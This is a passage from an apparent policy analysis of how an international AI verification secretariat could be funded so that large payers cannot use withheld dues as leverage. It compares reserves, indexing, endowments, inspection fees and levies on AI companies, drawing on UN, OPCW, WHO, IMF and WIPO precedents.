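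The United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel gives no budget or source of funds. It does say that the UN's digital technology office coordinates the secretariat, which includes people from the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO and can draw on other parts of the UN system. At least some of the panel's support therefore seems to come from organizations with their own budgets. Shortages at those organizations could affect the panel, including the UN's cash crisis and any shortfall from the American decision to leave UNESCO again.

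Borrowing staff has helped the panel start quickly. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) noted that a draft of the resolution called for "timely and adaptive outputs", unlike the mandates of most scientific panels. The members first met in March 2026 and had published their preliminary report by early July.

Shortly afterwards, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report left open how the panel secures its independence. A published budget that named every contributor would answer part of their question, though they were not writing specifically about money. The Secretary-General's proposals for voluntary AI financing, summarized in Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity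 building*, would pay for capacity-building, not the panel.

A scientific panel that relies on voluntary contributions can receive less than it spends. The IPCC's trust fund spent 6.9 million Swiss francs in 2025 and received 3.8 million, according to the IPCC. The fund still had 14.7 million francs at the start of 2026, enough for about two years of spending at that rate without new contributions.

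## Budget rules and reserves that limit a payer's leverage

The IPCC's trust fund could pay for about two years of work without new contributions. None of the three verification bodies has a reserve on that scale, so a large payer that withholds its dues can disrupt their work within months. The NYU Center on International Cooperation argues that the UN's financial rules "amplify political non-payment rather than absorb it", because they assume that members will pay in full and on time. The founders of an AI verification secretariat could keep government dues as its main income but write its financial rules on the assumption that some members will pay late or not in full.

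### Agreeing on the budget

*Automatic indexing* would raise the budget each year by a formula, so that supporters of the organization would not have to win a negotiation just to preserve its purchasing power. The formula can include workload as well as prices. Suppose prices and the number of inspected sites both rise by 3% a year, and members count only half of the growth in sites because they expect inspectors to become more efficient. The next budget would be:

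€200 million × 1.03 × 1.015 ≈ €209 million

After ten years at these rates, the budget would reach €312 million, or €438 million if the number of sites grew by 10% a year instead. Finance ministries would probably insist that members vote on any increase above a limit, such as 5% a year.

The IAEA's price adjustment is the closest precedent for an indexed budget among the verification bodies, but it doesn't account for workload, and members dropped it for 2026 and 2027 in an ordinary budget decision. An index would be harder to abandon if it were in the founding treaty and members needed a two-thirds majority to suspend it. The secretariat should not be able to raise its income by changing how it counts its work, so the formula could use the number of sites that governments declare.

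A *multi-year budget* gives a large payer fewer chances to demand cuts. The OPCW approves its budget two years at a time, but the second year is not secure. In the decision for 2026 and 2027, members defined the 2027 figure only "on a preliminary basis" and planned to reassess it in 2026.

Longer-term budgets need a default spending rule in case members cannot agree on the next budget. If the European Union begins a year without an agreed budget, its institutions can generally spend up to a twelfth of the previous year's budget each month. Under the same rule, the example organization could spend €16.7 million a month until its members agreed.

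If the default budget is last year's sum, a government that wants a freeze can get one by rejecting every proposal, whereas if the default rises with the index, that government has to persuade the others. Either default only authorizes spending, so the organization still needs the cash to cover it.

Members could also adopt the budget by a *vote that no single state can block*, as the UN already can. On 30 June 2026, the General Assembly's budget committee approved $446.4 million for the peacekeeping force in Lebanon by 139 votes to 4, with the United States voting against, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves Landmark Decision to Ease UN’s Chronic Liquidity Crisis*. The American delegate objected to passages about Israel's debt to the UN, not to the size of the budget.

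A simple headcount would revive the complaint that small payers spend large payers' money. A double majority could partly address this complaint. Suppose the example budget needs the support of two-thirds of the members and of states that owe at least 60% of the dues. State A owes 25% and state B owes 20%, so neither can block the budget alone. The other members owe only 55% between them, so the budget needs the support of at least one of the two.

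An outvoted government might withhold its dues, but giving it a veto does not guarantee payment either. Chen (2024), a former UN budget official, points out in *The Liquidity Crisis at the United Nations* that the US Congress continued to withhold money after the UN adopted its consensus rule in 1986.

### A lower ceiling on each state's share

A ceiling on each member's share of the budget limits how much income an organization can lose when one government stops paying. The UN's ceiling of 22% still leaves it heavily dependent on the United States. If the example organization set its ceiling at 15%, state A's dues would fall from €50 million to €30 million and state B's from €40 million to €30 million. The other members' combined dues would rise 27%, from €110 million to €140 million.

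The other members would pay more for an organization that depends less on two governments, and they might not think it worth the money. When the UN lowered its ceiling from 25% to 22%, some members resented having to cover the reduction in the American share. Chen reports that they accepted the change under intense pressure and because they wanted to keep the United States engaged. In doing so, they also rewarded a government for withholding contributions, and state A could use the same method to demand a ceiling of 10%.

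A ceiling can also keep a state's bill within what its own law allows. Congress has capped the American share of the UN's regular budget at 22%, which matches the UN's ceiling, so the cap causes no arrears. Congress regularly raised its 25% cap on peacekeeping between 2001 and 2016 but has not done so since fiscal year 2017, and arrears caused by that cap reached $1.1 billion in 2024. The founders of a new secretariat would need to find out what share each large payer's legislature will accept before they set the scale.

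### Payment before the year begins

If dues arrive before the year starts, managers know how much they can spend before they schedule inspections. The United States used to pay the UN this way. Until 1980 it took its dues for a calendar year from the fiscal year that had begun the previous October, so it was "always in a position to pay its contribution early", according to a passage that Chen quotes. The change under Reagan reversed this order.

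An existing organization can return to early payment only if late payers make up the lost year, though they could spread the cost. State A would pay €60 million a year instead of €50 million for five years, and would then be a full year ahead. At 4% interest, keeping €50 million permanently with the secretariat would cost state A €2 million a year.

A new organization has no lost year to make up, and it can choose its own financial year. If an AI secretariat's year began on 1 April, the US Congress would have six months after the start of its fiscal year to pass a full budget. Congress passed the 2026 budget in early February. The date would also suit Japan and India, and China's legislature normally approves its budget in March. An American payment that was on time for the new secretariat would be badly late for an organization whose year had begun 15 months earlier.

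This would remove an excuse and some accidental delays. But a government could still move its payment into the next fiscal year for a one-time saving, as the Reagan administration did. Early payment also depends on goodwill unless the rules penalize missing the date. The EU told the UN's budget committee in May that its members pay promptly and sometimes advance their contributions voluntarily, but that their "solidarity cannot substitute responsibility", according to the United Nations' *Amid Record High Arrears, UN Struggling to Survive as Organization*.

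### The size of the reserve

A reserve against withheld contributions, unlike a working capital fund, has to last as long as a political dispute, which can continue until the payer has a new budget or a new government.

| Who stops paying | Gap per year | Reserve for one year | Reserve for two years | Increase in the others' dues without a reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | €50 million | €50 million | €100 million | 33% |
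| State B | €40 million | €40 million | €80 million | 25% |
| States A and B | €90 million | €90 million | €180 million | 82% |

The last column assumes that the remaining members share the cost in proportion to their dues. If A stops paying, the others have to raise €200 million instead of €150 million. If both stop, the remaining members' bill rises from €110 million to €200 million.

A reserve of €100 million, or six months' spending, would therefore cover the loss of A's dues for two years, or of both payers' dues for just over 13 months. Two years is the time between American congressional elections, but only half a presidential term. Covering A's dues for all four years would take €200 million, which equals the organization's annual budget.

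Existing bodies are far from this level. Two years of American dues would be about €35 million at the OPCW, around four times its reserve target, and roughly €220 million at the IAEA. A reserve of one year of American dues, €17.6 million, would have covered all but €2.4 million of the OPCW's €20 million gap in November 2026, and the organization could probably have kept working until the end of the year by delaying some bills.

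The reserve target should be a share of the budget, because inflation erodes the value of a fixed sum. If dues rise by 3% a year, A will owe €67 million a year after ten years, and a reserve still at €100 million will cover 18 months of its dues instead of two years.

### Who would fill it

Members could pay into the reserve when they join. If each paid half a year's dues, A would provide €25 million, B €20 million and the others €55 million, a total of €100 million. If A later refused to pay its dues, its own deposit would cover the first six months. Members could instead add 10% to their dues for five years, but the organization would be poorly protected during that period.

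The smaller members could object that they did not create the risk. A fairer rule might require a deposit only from states whose share of the dues exceeds 10%. If A and B each deposited one year's dues, the reserve would hold €90 million, enough to replace both states' payments for a year. The rules would also have to let the secretariat use a state's deposit to cover what that state owes, even after it leaves.

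*Retained surpluses* would add money slowly. If the example organization underspent by 2% a year and kept all the unspent money, it would save €4 million a year and need 25 years to reach €100 million. In 2022 the UN General Assembly made an exception and moved $100 million in unspent money into its working capital fund. OPCW members instead put €1.5 million from their 2022 surplus into the 2025 general fund, according to the OPCW (2024). That helped pay for current work but did not build a reserve.

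Donors could also pay, though one that filled most of the reserve would gain influence of its own.

The organization needs a rule for refilling its reserve, whoever provides the first €100 million. By early 2026 the UN had drained both its working capital fund and a second reserve, according to PassBlue's *The UN Chief’s Plan to Ease the Organization’s Cash Crunch*. An AI secretariat could require late dues to go to the reserve first. If a member never paid, the others would have to refill the reserve themselves or accept that the next refusal to pay would do more damage.

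### Whether a reserve invites lateness

A finance ministry might delay payment if it knows that inspections will continue anyway. Legislators might also ask why an organization with €100 million in reserve needs more of their money. Chen told PassBlue that UN members similarly feared that the 2026 change to the surplus rule would make non-payment seem normal and weaken the incentive to pay.

There is only limited evidence for this fear. The OPCW had a small reserve in 2026, and the United States still did not pay on time. Chinese arrears at the UN have risen sharply since 2022, when the General Assembly enlarged the working capital fund. But $100 million was small compared with the UN's needs, and no one has shown that it affected China's decisions.

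A reserve could make withholding less attractive to a government that wants a concession. State A has the most leverage when the secretariat expects to miss next month's payroll. If the reserve can fund inspections for two years, A has to defend its unpaid bill in public for that long before the threat takes effect. But a reserve does not help if A wants to save money, because A can keep the €50 million and still benefit from the inspections.

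The rules could reduce this problem by charging late payers interest and by having the reserve cover less of the gap over time. If the reserve replaced all of A's dues for six months and half for the next 18, it would pay out €62.5 million over two years instead of €100 million. The organization would have time to adjust, and the other members would have a reason to keep pressing A to pay.

### Protected inspections

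The reserve can be smaller if the organization decides in advance which work to protect. Under a *protected core budget*, incoming dues would pay first for inspectors, their travel, laboratories, data systems and the administrators who support them.

Suppose this core costs €120 million of the example organization's €200 million budget. If A stops paying, the remaining €150 million covers the core and leaves €30 million for other work budgeted at €80 million. If both A and B stop, income falls to €110 million, which is €10 million less than the core needs. In theory, a €10 million reserve could then protect inspections for a year, while protecting the whole budget would take €90 million. The organization would in practice need much more than €10 million, because it could not end the contracts of all its other staff at once.

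The OPCW's budget has a separate chapter for verification, but that chapter does not set aside cash. By late November 2026, the organization had received about €60 million in dues, almost twice the €33.2 million in that chapter, and it still had to pause operational work. Protecting a core of verification work would have required a year-round rule that kept money for inspections separate from money for other bills.

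Members would also disagree about what belongs in the core. The OPCW's members call international cooperation and assistance "a core operational activity" in their decision on the 2026–2027 budget, and note that some past budgets moved unspent money out of it. Poorer members would be reluctant to accept a rule that cancelled their training first when one rich state refused to pay. A state that disliked the training could also withhold its dues, expecting the training to be cut.

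### A standby duty on other members

A *standby guarantee* would oblige the other members to cover part of a shortfall. For example, if A had not paid by 1 July, the secretariat could bill the other members up to 10% extra and credit them when A paid. State B and the smaller members would provide €15 million a year, so the reserve would have to cover €35 million a year, or €70 million over two years instead of €100 million.

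The World Bank has a similar promise from its member governments, called *callable capital*. They pay in only a small part of the capital they subscribe, and the bank can demand the rest if it cannot meet its obligations to its creditors. It has never had to. That record helps explain why governments are willing to make the promise, but an AI secretariat might need the money in its first years.

UN peacekeeping has no agreed guarantee, and the UN still covers cash shortages by delaying repayments to countries that send troops and equipment. In spring 2026 Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77, put the debt for equipment alone at about $483 million. Chen notes that for years these delays protected peacekeeping from some of the disruption that affected other UN work. A secretariat without a standby rule would probably also pass its cash shortages on to others, such as suppliers, staff or the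 national laboratories that analyse its samples.

Members that pay on time would resist most strongly. The EU told the UN committee that the burden of the crisis must not keep falling on such states. The guarantee also weakens as more states stop paying. If A and B both stopped, a 10% surcharge on the rest would cover only €11 million of the €90 million gap. Small members might then stop paying too, to avoid funding an agreement that the two most important states had abandoned.

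### Binding a legislature

One objection to all of these rules is that a treaty cannot make a legislature vote for money. The US Constitution, for example, lets the Treasury spend only what Congress has appropriated by law. Under international law, a state cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for breaking a treaty, but no international court can take €50 million from a government's account.

A legislature's attitude can also reverse. In 1962 the American government told the International Court of Justice that the UN Charter's language on members' duty to pay was "mandatory". After the court gave its opinion, Congress passed a law calling for prompt payment of all assessments, according to Chen. By the 1980s, Congress was withholding payments. In June 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Congress that the administration intended to keep using the dues as "leverage" for UN reform, PassBlue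 reports.

One way to limit a payer's leverage is a *permanent appropriation*, a law that authorizes payment every year until the legislature repeals it. The United States pays the interest on its national debt this way. It has also made long commitments to foreign governments. In 2024 Congress approved about $7 billion over 20 years for Palau, Micronesia and the Marshall Islands under agreements that give the American military access to a large area of the Pacific.

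A permanent appropriation keeps paying unless future legislators pass a repeal, which in the United States the president can veto. With yearly funding, opponents can stop a payment by blocking or delaying a budget. For state A, the law could name the secretariat, the share and the payment date. A parliament would probably add a maximum sum so that other governments could not increase the state's payment without limit.

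A law of this kind gives less protection against the executive. As of 2007, the US government had not sent the CTBTO $14 million that Congress had approved. The law would have to order the treasury to pay on a fixed date, rather than leave the decision to the foreign ministry. Even then, a determined president might delay the payment until a court objected.

*Prepaid instalments* avoid this problem for a while, because the secretariat already has the money. Governments could make their first payments when they ratify the treaty, since support for it is strongest then. If A paid €150 million for the first three years and then another year's dues each January, it would always be two years ahead when the next payment fell due. This gives the same protection against A as the €100 million reserve, and A provides all the money. At an interest rate of 4%, paying the second and third years' dues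 early would cost A about €6 million.

The treaty would have to bar a refund if A withdrew, or the protection would disappear when the organization needed it. That condition could make ratification harder, because legislators would be giving several years of funding to an organization with no record and could not reduce the next payment if it performed badly. One year's prepayment might be easier to accept.

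A government can also give a *promissory note*, a written promise to pay on demand. The World Bank's fund for the poorest countries accepts such notes and cashes them over several years. But a note is secure only if the legislature has already approved the money behind it.

The treaty could also make some of its *benefits depend on payment*. During the UN negotiations in 2026, Russia proposed limiting recruitment of nationals from states whose arrears exceeded one budget period, and restricting new contracts for companies registered in those states. The UN specialist Ronny Patz told PassBlue that such measures were "quite unlikely". The measures would have directly affected the United States, whose agreement the other members wanted.

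An AI secretariat might have more valuable benefits to withhold. MIRI's draft requires approval for some training runs, and the secretariat could delay decisions on applications from companies in states that had not paid. A company waiting to train a model would then have a reason to lobby its legislature to pay the dues, which would be small compared with the company's computing costs. But the government could let the company train without approval, which would turn a missed payment into a breach of the treaty's main limits.

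The American departure from the World Health Organization (WHO) shows how weak a payment condition can be when a government no longer wants what the organization offers. When the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on one year's notice, provided that it met its financial obligations for that fiscal year. Its notice expired in January 2026, but it had not paid its dues for 2024 or 2025, about $260 million in total, according to Free Malaysia Today's *WHO chief says turmoil creates chance for reset* (2026). The dues were still unpaid when the WHO took down the American flag at its headquarters.

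These methods can change the default, provide a year or two of warning and make refusal more expensive, but none can force a government to pay forever. Even a year's warning would be a large improvement for an organization that may have only weeks of cash.

### The WHO's higher dues

The WHO's experience is the best recent evidence on whether governments will accept more compulsory funding. Dues provided all of its income when it began in 1948 but only 20% of its base budget by 2017, according to Premium Times' *WHO says finances stabilised after restructuring, funding shocks*. Voluntary contributions, most of them earmarked, supplied the rest.

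In January 2021, the WHO's members set up a working group on its finances, and in May 2022 they adopted the group's recommendations in full. The main one was to raise dues gradually to half of the core budget by 2030–2031 at the latest, according to *World Health Assembly agrees historic decision to sustainably finance WHO* (2022), published by PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas.

WHO members approved a first increase of 20% in their membership fees for 2024–2025 and a second increase for 2026–2027 (WHO, 2025). The second vote came in May 2025, four months after the United States had given notice that it would leave, and at a time when many members were cutting aid. Health Policy Watch's *Nations approve WHO membership fee increase as US exit squeezes budget* describes tense talks before the vote and uncertainty about whether the increase would pass.

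*WHO secures 60% of base budget for the next two years* (Chakamba, 2025) puts the increase at roughly $180 million over two years. Health Policy Watch puts dues at 40% of the new base budget of $4.2 billion. But if a 20% increase is worth $180 million, dues total only about $1.1 billion, or roughly a quarter of that budget, so the organization may be further from its target than the 40% figure suggests.

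The extra money did not replace what the WHO lost. The American decision left a gap of roughly $600 million up to the end of 2025, and the organization cut its planned budget for 2026–2027 by about 20%, according to Swissinfo's *How funding cuts shook up the World Health Organization*. By early 2026, it had eliminated 1,241 posts. Its head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said in May 2026 that the cuts would have been "much worse" without the two increases, according to Infobae's *Tedros pide a los Estados miembros cumplir con los aumentos pendientes* (2026). He had reason to emphasize their value, because he was asking for three more, due in 2027, 2029 and 2031, but $180 million in flexible money would have saved some jobs.

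The 2022 agreement set a target and a timetable, but members must still approve each step. They did not agree to index dues automatically or to cover each other's unpaid dues. Keeping the power to stop probably made the original promise easier for them to accept. A verification secretariat could build its reserve the same way, with a small addition to dues in each budget and a vote before each increase.

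Governments also accept new financial rules more readily when a crisis is close. In March 2026, UN members failed to agree on a change to the surplus rule after weeks of negotiation, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee (Administrative and Budgetary) Approves Five Texts*. They adopted the change by consensus in June, when the organization had only weeks of cash left. The United States had proposed a five-year trial, longer than the three years the Group of 77 and China wanted, PassBlue reports. A government that withholds dues may still support rules that keep an organization solvent, at least when those rules do not increase the dues it owes.

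The WHO's members could also offset part of their higher dues by cutting their voluntary contributions. The OPCW and the CTBTO already depend mainly on dues, so their members have fewer voluntary contributions to cut. An AI secretariat funded by dues from the start would be in the same position, and most of the money for its reserve would have to be new.

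## Income that does not depend on yearly government payments

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency that handles international patent applications, expects about 96% of its income for 2026 and 2027 to come from fees, according to its *Results, Budget, Risk and Performance*. If its member states stopped paying their dues, it could continue almost unchanged. A verification body has less to sell, but it could draw income from investments, charge the states it inspects or take a share of a revenue stream. Each of these has been tried somewhere, and each replaces dependence on a legislature's yearly vote with dependence on another source.

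### An endowment

An *endowment* is a sum that an organization invests and keeps, spending only part of the returns. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) earns its income mainly by lending to governments in financial trouble. In 2007 it was making few loans and faced deficits, according to the former US Treasury official Mark Sobel. Its members agreed to sell some of its gold and invest the profits in an endowment. By December 2010 the IMF had sold 403.3 tonnes for a profit of 6.85 billion special drawing rights (SDR, its unit of account). It put SDR 4.4 billion of this into the endowment, according to the IMF.

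In 2008, the IMF planned to pay out 3% a year from its endowment while preserving the endowment's real value, an official told the IMF's magazine. It did not make its first payout until the financial year that ended in April 2025. That payout was $200 million, or about 2% of the endowment's value, according to the IMF's *Review of the Fund's Income Position for FY 2025 and FY 2026* (2025). It covered 13% of the Fund's administrative budget of $1,488 million. The next payout was $208 million, according to *The Fund's Income Position for FY 2026* (IMF, 2026).

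The IMF could afford to wait because lending had recovered and brought in about twice what the organization spent. A new secretariat without other income would need an endowment large enough to pay its bills from the first year. If the endowment pays out 4% a year, replacing the €90 million that states A and B owe in the example budget would take:

€90 million ÷ 0.04 = €2.25 billion

| Yearly payout | To replace A's and B's dues | To replace all dues | Equivalent in years of dues |
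|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | €2.25 billion | €5 billion | 25 |
| 3% | €3 billion | €6.7 billion | 33 |
| 2% | €4.5 billion | €10 billion | 50 |

At the IMF's cautious initial payout rate of 2%, an organization with a budget of €200 million would need an endowment about as large as the IMF's.

These sums assume that the investments earn the payout rate on top of inflation. With inflation at 3%, a 4% payout requires a return of about 7% a year. They also assume that costs rise no faster than prices. If a growing workload adds another 1.5% a year, the endowment has to grow as well, and the organization can spend less of the return:

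€90 million ÷ (0.04 − 0.015) = €3.6 billion

To replace its dues with income from a fund that pays out 4% a year, state A would have to contribute €1.25 billion at the start. If A borrowed the money at 4%, it would pay €50 million a year in interest, the same amount as its dues. But its legislature would have to approve 25 years' worth of dues at once and could never withhold any of the money later. Few legislatures would do that for an organization with no track record.

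The IMF did not face this problem because it already owned the gold, but it still needed its members' consent to sell it. The sale required an 85% majority on the Executive Board, and the American director could vote for it only if Congress approved, according to the IMF (2015). The United States has more than 15% of the votes, so Congress could have stopped the plan. An endowment needs the largest payer's consent only once, rather than every year as dues do.

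Once the money is invested, the main danger is market losses. In 2021 IMF staff proposed delaying the first payout by a year, until they had reviewed the investment strategy and the likely returns. Under the present rules, staff would recommend suspending payouts if the endowment fell below the value of the money originally invested, adjusted for inflation. The IMF can manage without its payout for a few years. But if the example organization depended entirely on a new €5 billion endowment that fell to €4 billion in its first year, the same rule would protect the capital by cutting off the inspectors' whole income. If the organization instead paid out 4% of the endowment's current value, it would have €160 million that year and would need a reserve to cover the other €40 million of its €200 million budget.

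A small endowment is more realistic. If states A and B both stopped paying, the other members' €110 million would fall €10 million short of the €120 million cost of protected inspections. A €250 million endowment paying out 4% a year would cover that gap for as long as the other members kept paying.

### Charging the inspected state

The OPCW's *Article IV* says that, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that possesses chemical weapons must pay to destroy them. The state must also pay for the inspectors who check their storage and destruction, unless the Executive Council decides otherwise. Article V applies the same rule to factories that made the weapons. The rule seems fair, because otherwise countries that never built chemical weapons would share the cost of supervising those that did.

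The OPCW billed states for inspections only after carrying them out. Kelle (2001), in *Implementation on a Low Flame*, pointed out that this left a funding gap even if every state paid immediately, because the OPCW had already spent the money. On 30 April 2001, the United States and Russia, which had the largest stockpiles, owed €2.1 million and €0.9 million for inspections, together 84% of the unpaid total. China, France, Iran, Japan, South Korea and the UK had paid in full.

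Figures in GAO's *Chemical Weapons* (2002), a study by the office that audits the US government for Congress, show how the problem developed. The last column below is the total invoiced so far minus the total collected so far.

| Year | Inspection income expected in the budget | Invoiced | Unpaid invoices at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–98 | $8.2 million | $5.9 million | $5.7 million |
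| 1999 | $6.6 million | $3.3 million | $4.9 million |
| 2000 | $5.1 million | $3.3 million | $3.7 million |
| 2001 | $3.6 million | $2.6 million | $3.0 million |

(In 2001 dollars.)

Over the whole period, the OPCW budgeted for $8.3 million more in income than it ever invoiced, almost three times the sum still unpaid at the end. The secretariat based its forecasts on governments' plans for destroying their weapons, and the State Department said those plans overstated the work by 30% or more. When an inspection was cancelled, the OPCW saved some travel costs but still paid the inspectors' salaries.

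The OPCW contributed to the delays by sending invoices late. Some invoices contained errors, and governments withheld payment until the OPCW corrected them. The United States and Russia also had trouble finding a budget to pay from and getting their legislatures to approve the money, and they often paid several years after receiving the bill.

In 2001, states paid almost none of what the OPCW invoiced them for that year's inspections. The OPCW (2002) reports that its budget assumed €4 million from these invoices, but the secretariat billed €2.8 million and had received only €45,500 of that by 31 December. GAO's figures imply that it also collected about $3.2 million during the year, nearly all for earlier inspections, so the unpaid 2001 invoices do not explain the whole shortage. Some members had also not paid their ordinary dues, and staff costs had risen more than the budget allowed. Facing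 a projected cash deficit of €4.3 million, the OPCW froze recruitment and carried out only 200 of its 293 planned inspections.

The OPCW kept inspectors permanently at every operating destruction plant, and most of the cuts fell elsewhere. It carried out 75 of its 132 planned inspections of the chemical industry (57%), compared with 125 of the other 161 planned inspections (78%). So when the United States and Russia paid late for inspections of their own weapons, one result was fewer inspections of chemical factories around the world.

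A state could deposit a year's inspection costs in advance, and the secretariat would draw on the deposit as inspectors did the work, so it would not have to wait for reimbursement. In 2002 the United States was considering paying inspectors' salaries in advance. The OPCW also cut its forecasts of inspection income by 30%. Governments kept the basic reimbursement system, and reimbursements were still part of the OPCW's income in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service.

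Advance payment would not reduce an AI secretariat's dependence on its largest payers. Suppose inspectors at 200 sites cost €86 million, as in the low estimate for the secretariat, and half the sites are in state A. If states were charged by site, A would pay €43 million for inspectors, plus 25% of the other €114 million in the budget, or €28.5 million. Its total bill would rise from €50 million to €71.5 million, and its share of the organization's income from 25% to 36%. Charging inspected states is fairer only if fairness means that the host pays, and in this case it gives the host more leverage.

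Charging for each inspection also gives the state a financial reason to ask for fewer of them. A flat yearly charge for each site would remove that incentive, because the bill would not depend on the number of inspections.

### Fees for a service

WIPO charges for services that its users want. A company can file one international patent application under the Patent Cooperation Treaty instead of starting with a separate application in each country, and WIPO offers similar services for trademarks and designs. It expects to earn 945 million Swiss francs over 2026 and 2027 combined and to spend about 885 million.

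WIPO's fees have made governments' dues almost irrelevant to its finances. In 2017 it proposed cutting members' contributions for the next two years by 10%, to 31.3 million Swiss francs, or 3.8% of its income, according to Intellectual Property Watch (2017). A government that withheld its dues could not have interrupted much of the agency's work. Keeping its companies out of the patent system would have had more effect, but those companies would have objected.

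The weakness is dependence on one product. Patent fees bring in 76% of WIPO's revenue, and the agency expects them to fall by 3.5%, to 717 million francs, according to the Ukrainian National Office for Intellectual Property and Innovations. *WIPO Looks To Diversify Its Revenue Sources From High Dependence On PCT* (New, 2018) reported that the agency was already trying to broaden its income in 2018. A 3.5% fall does little harm to WIPO, which plans a surplus of 60 million francs, but the same percentage fall could force an inspectorate with no surplus to cancel visits.

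Inspection is harder to sell because it mainly benefits someone other than the owner of the inspected site. When an inspector confirms that a data centre in state A is following the rules, state B is reassured, while the owner gains little and has to let outsiders into its building. The owner will pay only if it needs the inspector's certificate for something it wants to do.

An AI treaty could create that need. MIRI's draft would do so by requiring approval for some training runs and monitoring of large groups of chips. If the owners of 200 sites each paid €450,000 a year for the right to operate, the secretariat would receive €90 million, the same amount as from states A and B. The fee would have to depend on a site's size, because a site with 100,000 H100 chips worth about $3.1 billion could easily pay €450,000, but a university with chips worth $600,000 could not.

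A secretariat that earned money from approvals would have a reason to grant them. It would also earn less if companies gave up large training runs because of the treaty, but it would still have to search for secret ones. A fixed fee for each declared site would avoid part of this problem. However, there is no one to charge for the most expensive work, such as looking for undeclared chips.

### A share of Iraq's oil sales

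The UN inspectors who were looking for banned weapons in Iraq had another kind of income. Under the oil-for-food programme, which ran from December 1996 to March 2003, Iraq could sell oil despite international sanctions. The proceeds went into an account that the UN controlled and Saddam Hussein's government could not reach, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq*. The UN then divided the money. The Iraq Inquiry, a British investigation of the 2003 war, lists the shares:

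- 72% for humanitarian supplies
- 25% for compensation to Kuwait
- 2.2% for running the programme
- 0.8% for the inspection commission, known as UNMOVIC

More than $67 billion in oil revenue passed through the programme, according to GAO's *United Nations* (2006). If the inspectors' share was 0.8% throughout, it came to about $540 million, or some $86 million a year.

At the OPCW, an inspected state could create a shortage by not paying its bill. Iraq could not, because the UN took the inspectors' share of Iraq's oil revenue before spending any of it on the country's behalf. Iraq could still have stopped the inspectors' income by refusing to sell oil, but it would have lost more than a hundred times as much as they did.

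The arrangement also depended on the Security Council, which extended it for 180 days at a time, according to resolutions collected in the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait*. Any of the Council's five permanent members could veto an extension. The inspectors' funding therefore depended on a vote every six months instead of a yearly budget vote, though far more than their pay was at stake in each extension.

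UNMOVIC continued to receive money after the Iraq war, when there was little left to inspect and nobody had found the weapons it was created to remove. The Washington Times (2005) reported that Iraq's new government objected that year to spending $1 million a month on the commission. The Council did not end the commission's mandate until 2007, according to the United Nations (2008). At the same monthly rate, two more years would have cost Iraq about $24 million.

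The UN could impose these terms because Iraq had lost a war and was under sanctions. The United States and China would not let a foreign official hold their AI companies' revenue and pass on what was left. The precedent is useful mainly for showing that an inspectorate is much safer when it receives its share first than when it has to bill the state that received the money.

*A levy on AI companies or computing power* could create a similar stream by agreement, but its effect on states' leverage would depend on who collected it. If national treasuries collected the money and passed it on, state A could still withhold it, as it can withhold its dues today. If companies paid the secretariat directly, A's legislature could no longer stop the inspections by failing to pass a budget. It would have to forbid its companies to pay, which is a public act and harder to explain as a delay. Some of the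 leverage would then move to the companies, especially if a few of them owned most of the chips. The levy could be small relative to the industry. Four million H100s at $31,000 each cost $124 billion, or $31 billion a year over a four-year life, and the example budget would be less than 1% of that yearly cost.

### Yearly budgets as a means of control

A secretariat that never has to ask for money may stop explaining its spending. The yearly budget negotiation forces the head of the secretariat to justify posts, answer questions and make concessions. Member governments usually have few other ways to influence an international staff. They can't vote officials out, and immunities protect the organization from most lawsuits.

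The OPCW's financial problems around 2001 support this view. Its external auditor and financial advisers had been calling for more realistic budgets since 1998, but GAO found in 2002 that the secretariat had still not fully carried out their recommendations. By then money had run short, and the secretariat was lowering its income forecasts, sending invoices sooner and leaving long-term debtors' dues out of its spending plans. The cash crisis led to more change than several years of audit reports had, but it also meant that the OPCW carried out 93 fewer inspections.

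The oil-for-food programme is a worse example. GAO concluded from it that the UN needed stronger internal controls and more oversight, and in 2005 Iraq was still paying for an investigation into the programme's mismanagement. Governments may have been less careful about where the money went because no member state's taxpayers were funding the programme.

But governments can control a budget without supplying the cash. WIPO's members approve its programme and budget every two years, even though companies provide nearly all the money. According to WIPO, members reviewed the 2026–2027 budget sector by sector and changed some of its performance measures before approving it. The same arrangement would work for a secretariat funded by an endowment or a levy. Members could refuse to authorize a new programme, but no single member could leave the staff without pay.

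Such income would give the largest contributors less influence than they have now. According to the Centre on Knowledge Governance's *No Breakthroughs at WIPO*, the United States wanted to remove all references to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals from WIPO's 2026–2027 budget, but most members disagreed and the references stayed. China, Brazil and Canada wanted more detail on transfers of money between and within sectors, and the secretariat offered further discussion instead of an immediate change. If WIPO had depended on their dues, these governments could have made both requests harder to refuse, which might have been an improvement in one case but not the other.

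### From states to companies

Many thousands of patent applicants pay WIPO, so no single applicant can threaten its budget. An AI secretariat would have far fewer customers. If five companies provided the example organization's €200 million in equal parts, each would pay €40 million, as much as state B. Any of them could withhold its payment during a dispute over an inspection, challenge the fee in court or go bankrupt. Governments can withhold payment too, but they owe their dues under a treaty and rarely cease to exist.

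The companies would also have a more direct interest in the results than states would, because a company could lose billions if inspectors stopped its training run. It could offer the secretariat's specialists jobs at several times their salaries. Even without pressure, a secretariat that relied on the industry's growth for its income might hesitate to recommend a limit that would shrink the industry.

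Several rules would reduce the danger. Companies could pay into one common account, so that inspectors would not know or care which company paid for a visit. Members, not the secretariat, could set the rates. Companies could owe their fees in advance and lose permission to operate if they did not pay. No verification body can impose that penalty on a state. The secretariat could also keep its income from companies below a fixed share of the total. At 20%, the organization would lose €40 million if all five companies stopped paying and €8 million if one did.

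A company's government would still have to enforce any penalties against it. If state A refused, its companies could stop paying without consequence. The dispute would then be between A and the secretariat again, and A could say that it had not broken any promise to pay.

### Audit, fixed terms and renewal votes

Governments could replace part of the control they now have through yearly budgets with three rules, each with its own weaknesses.

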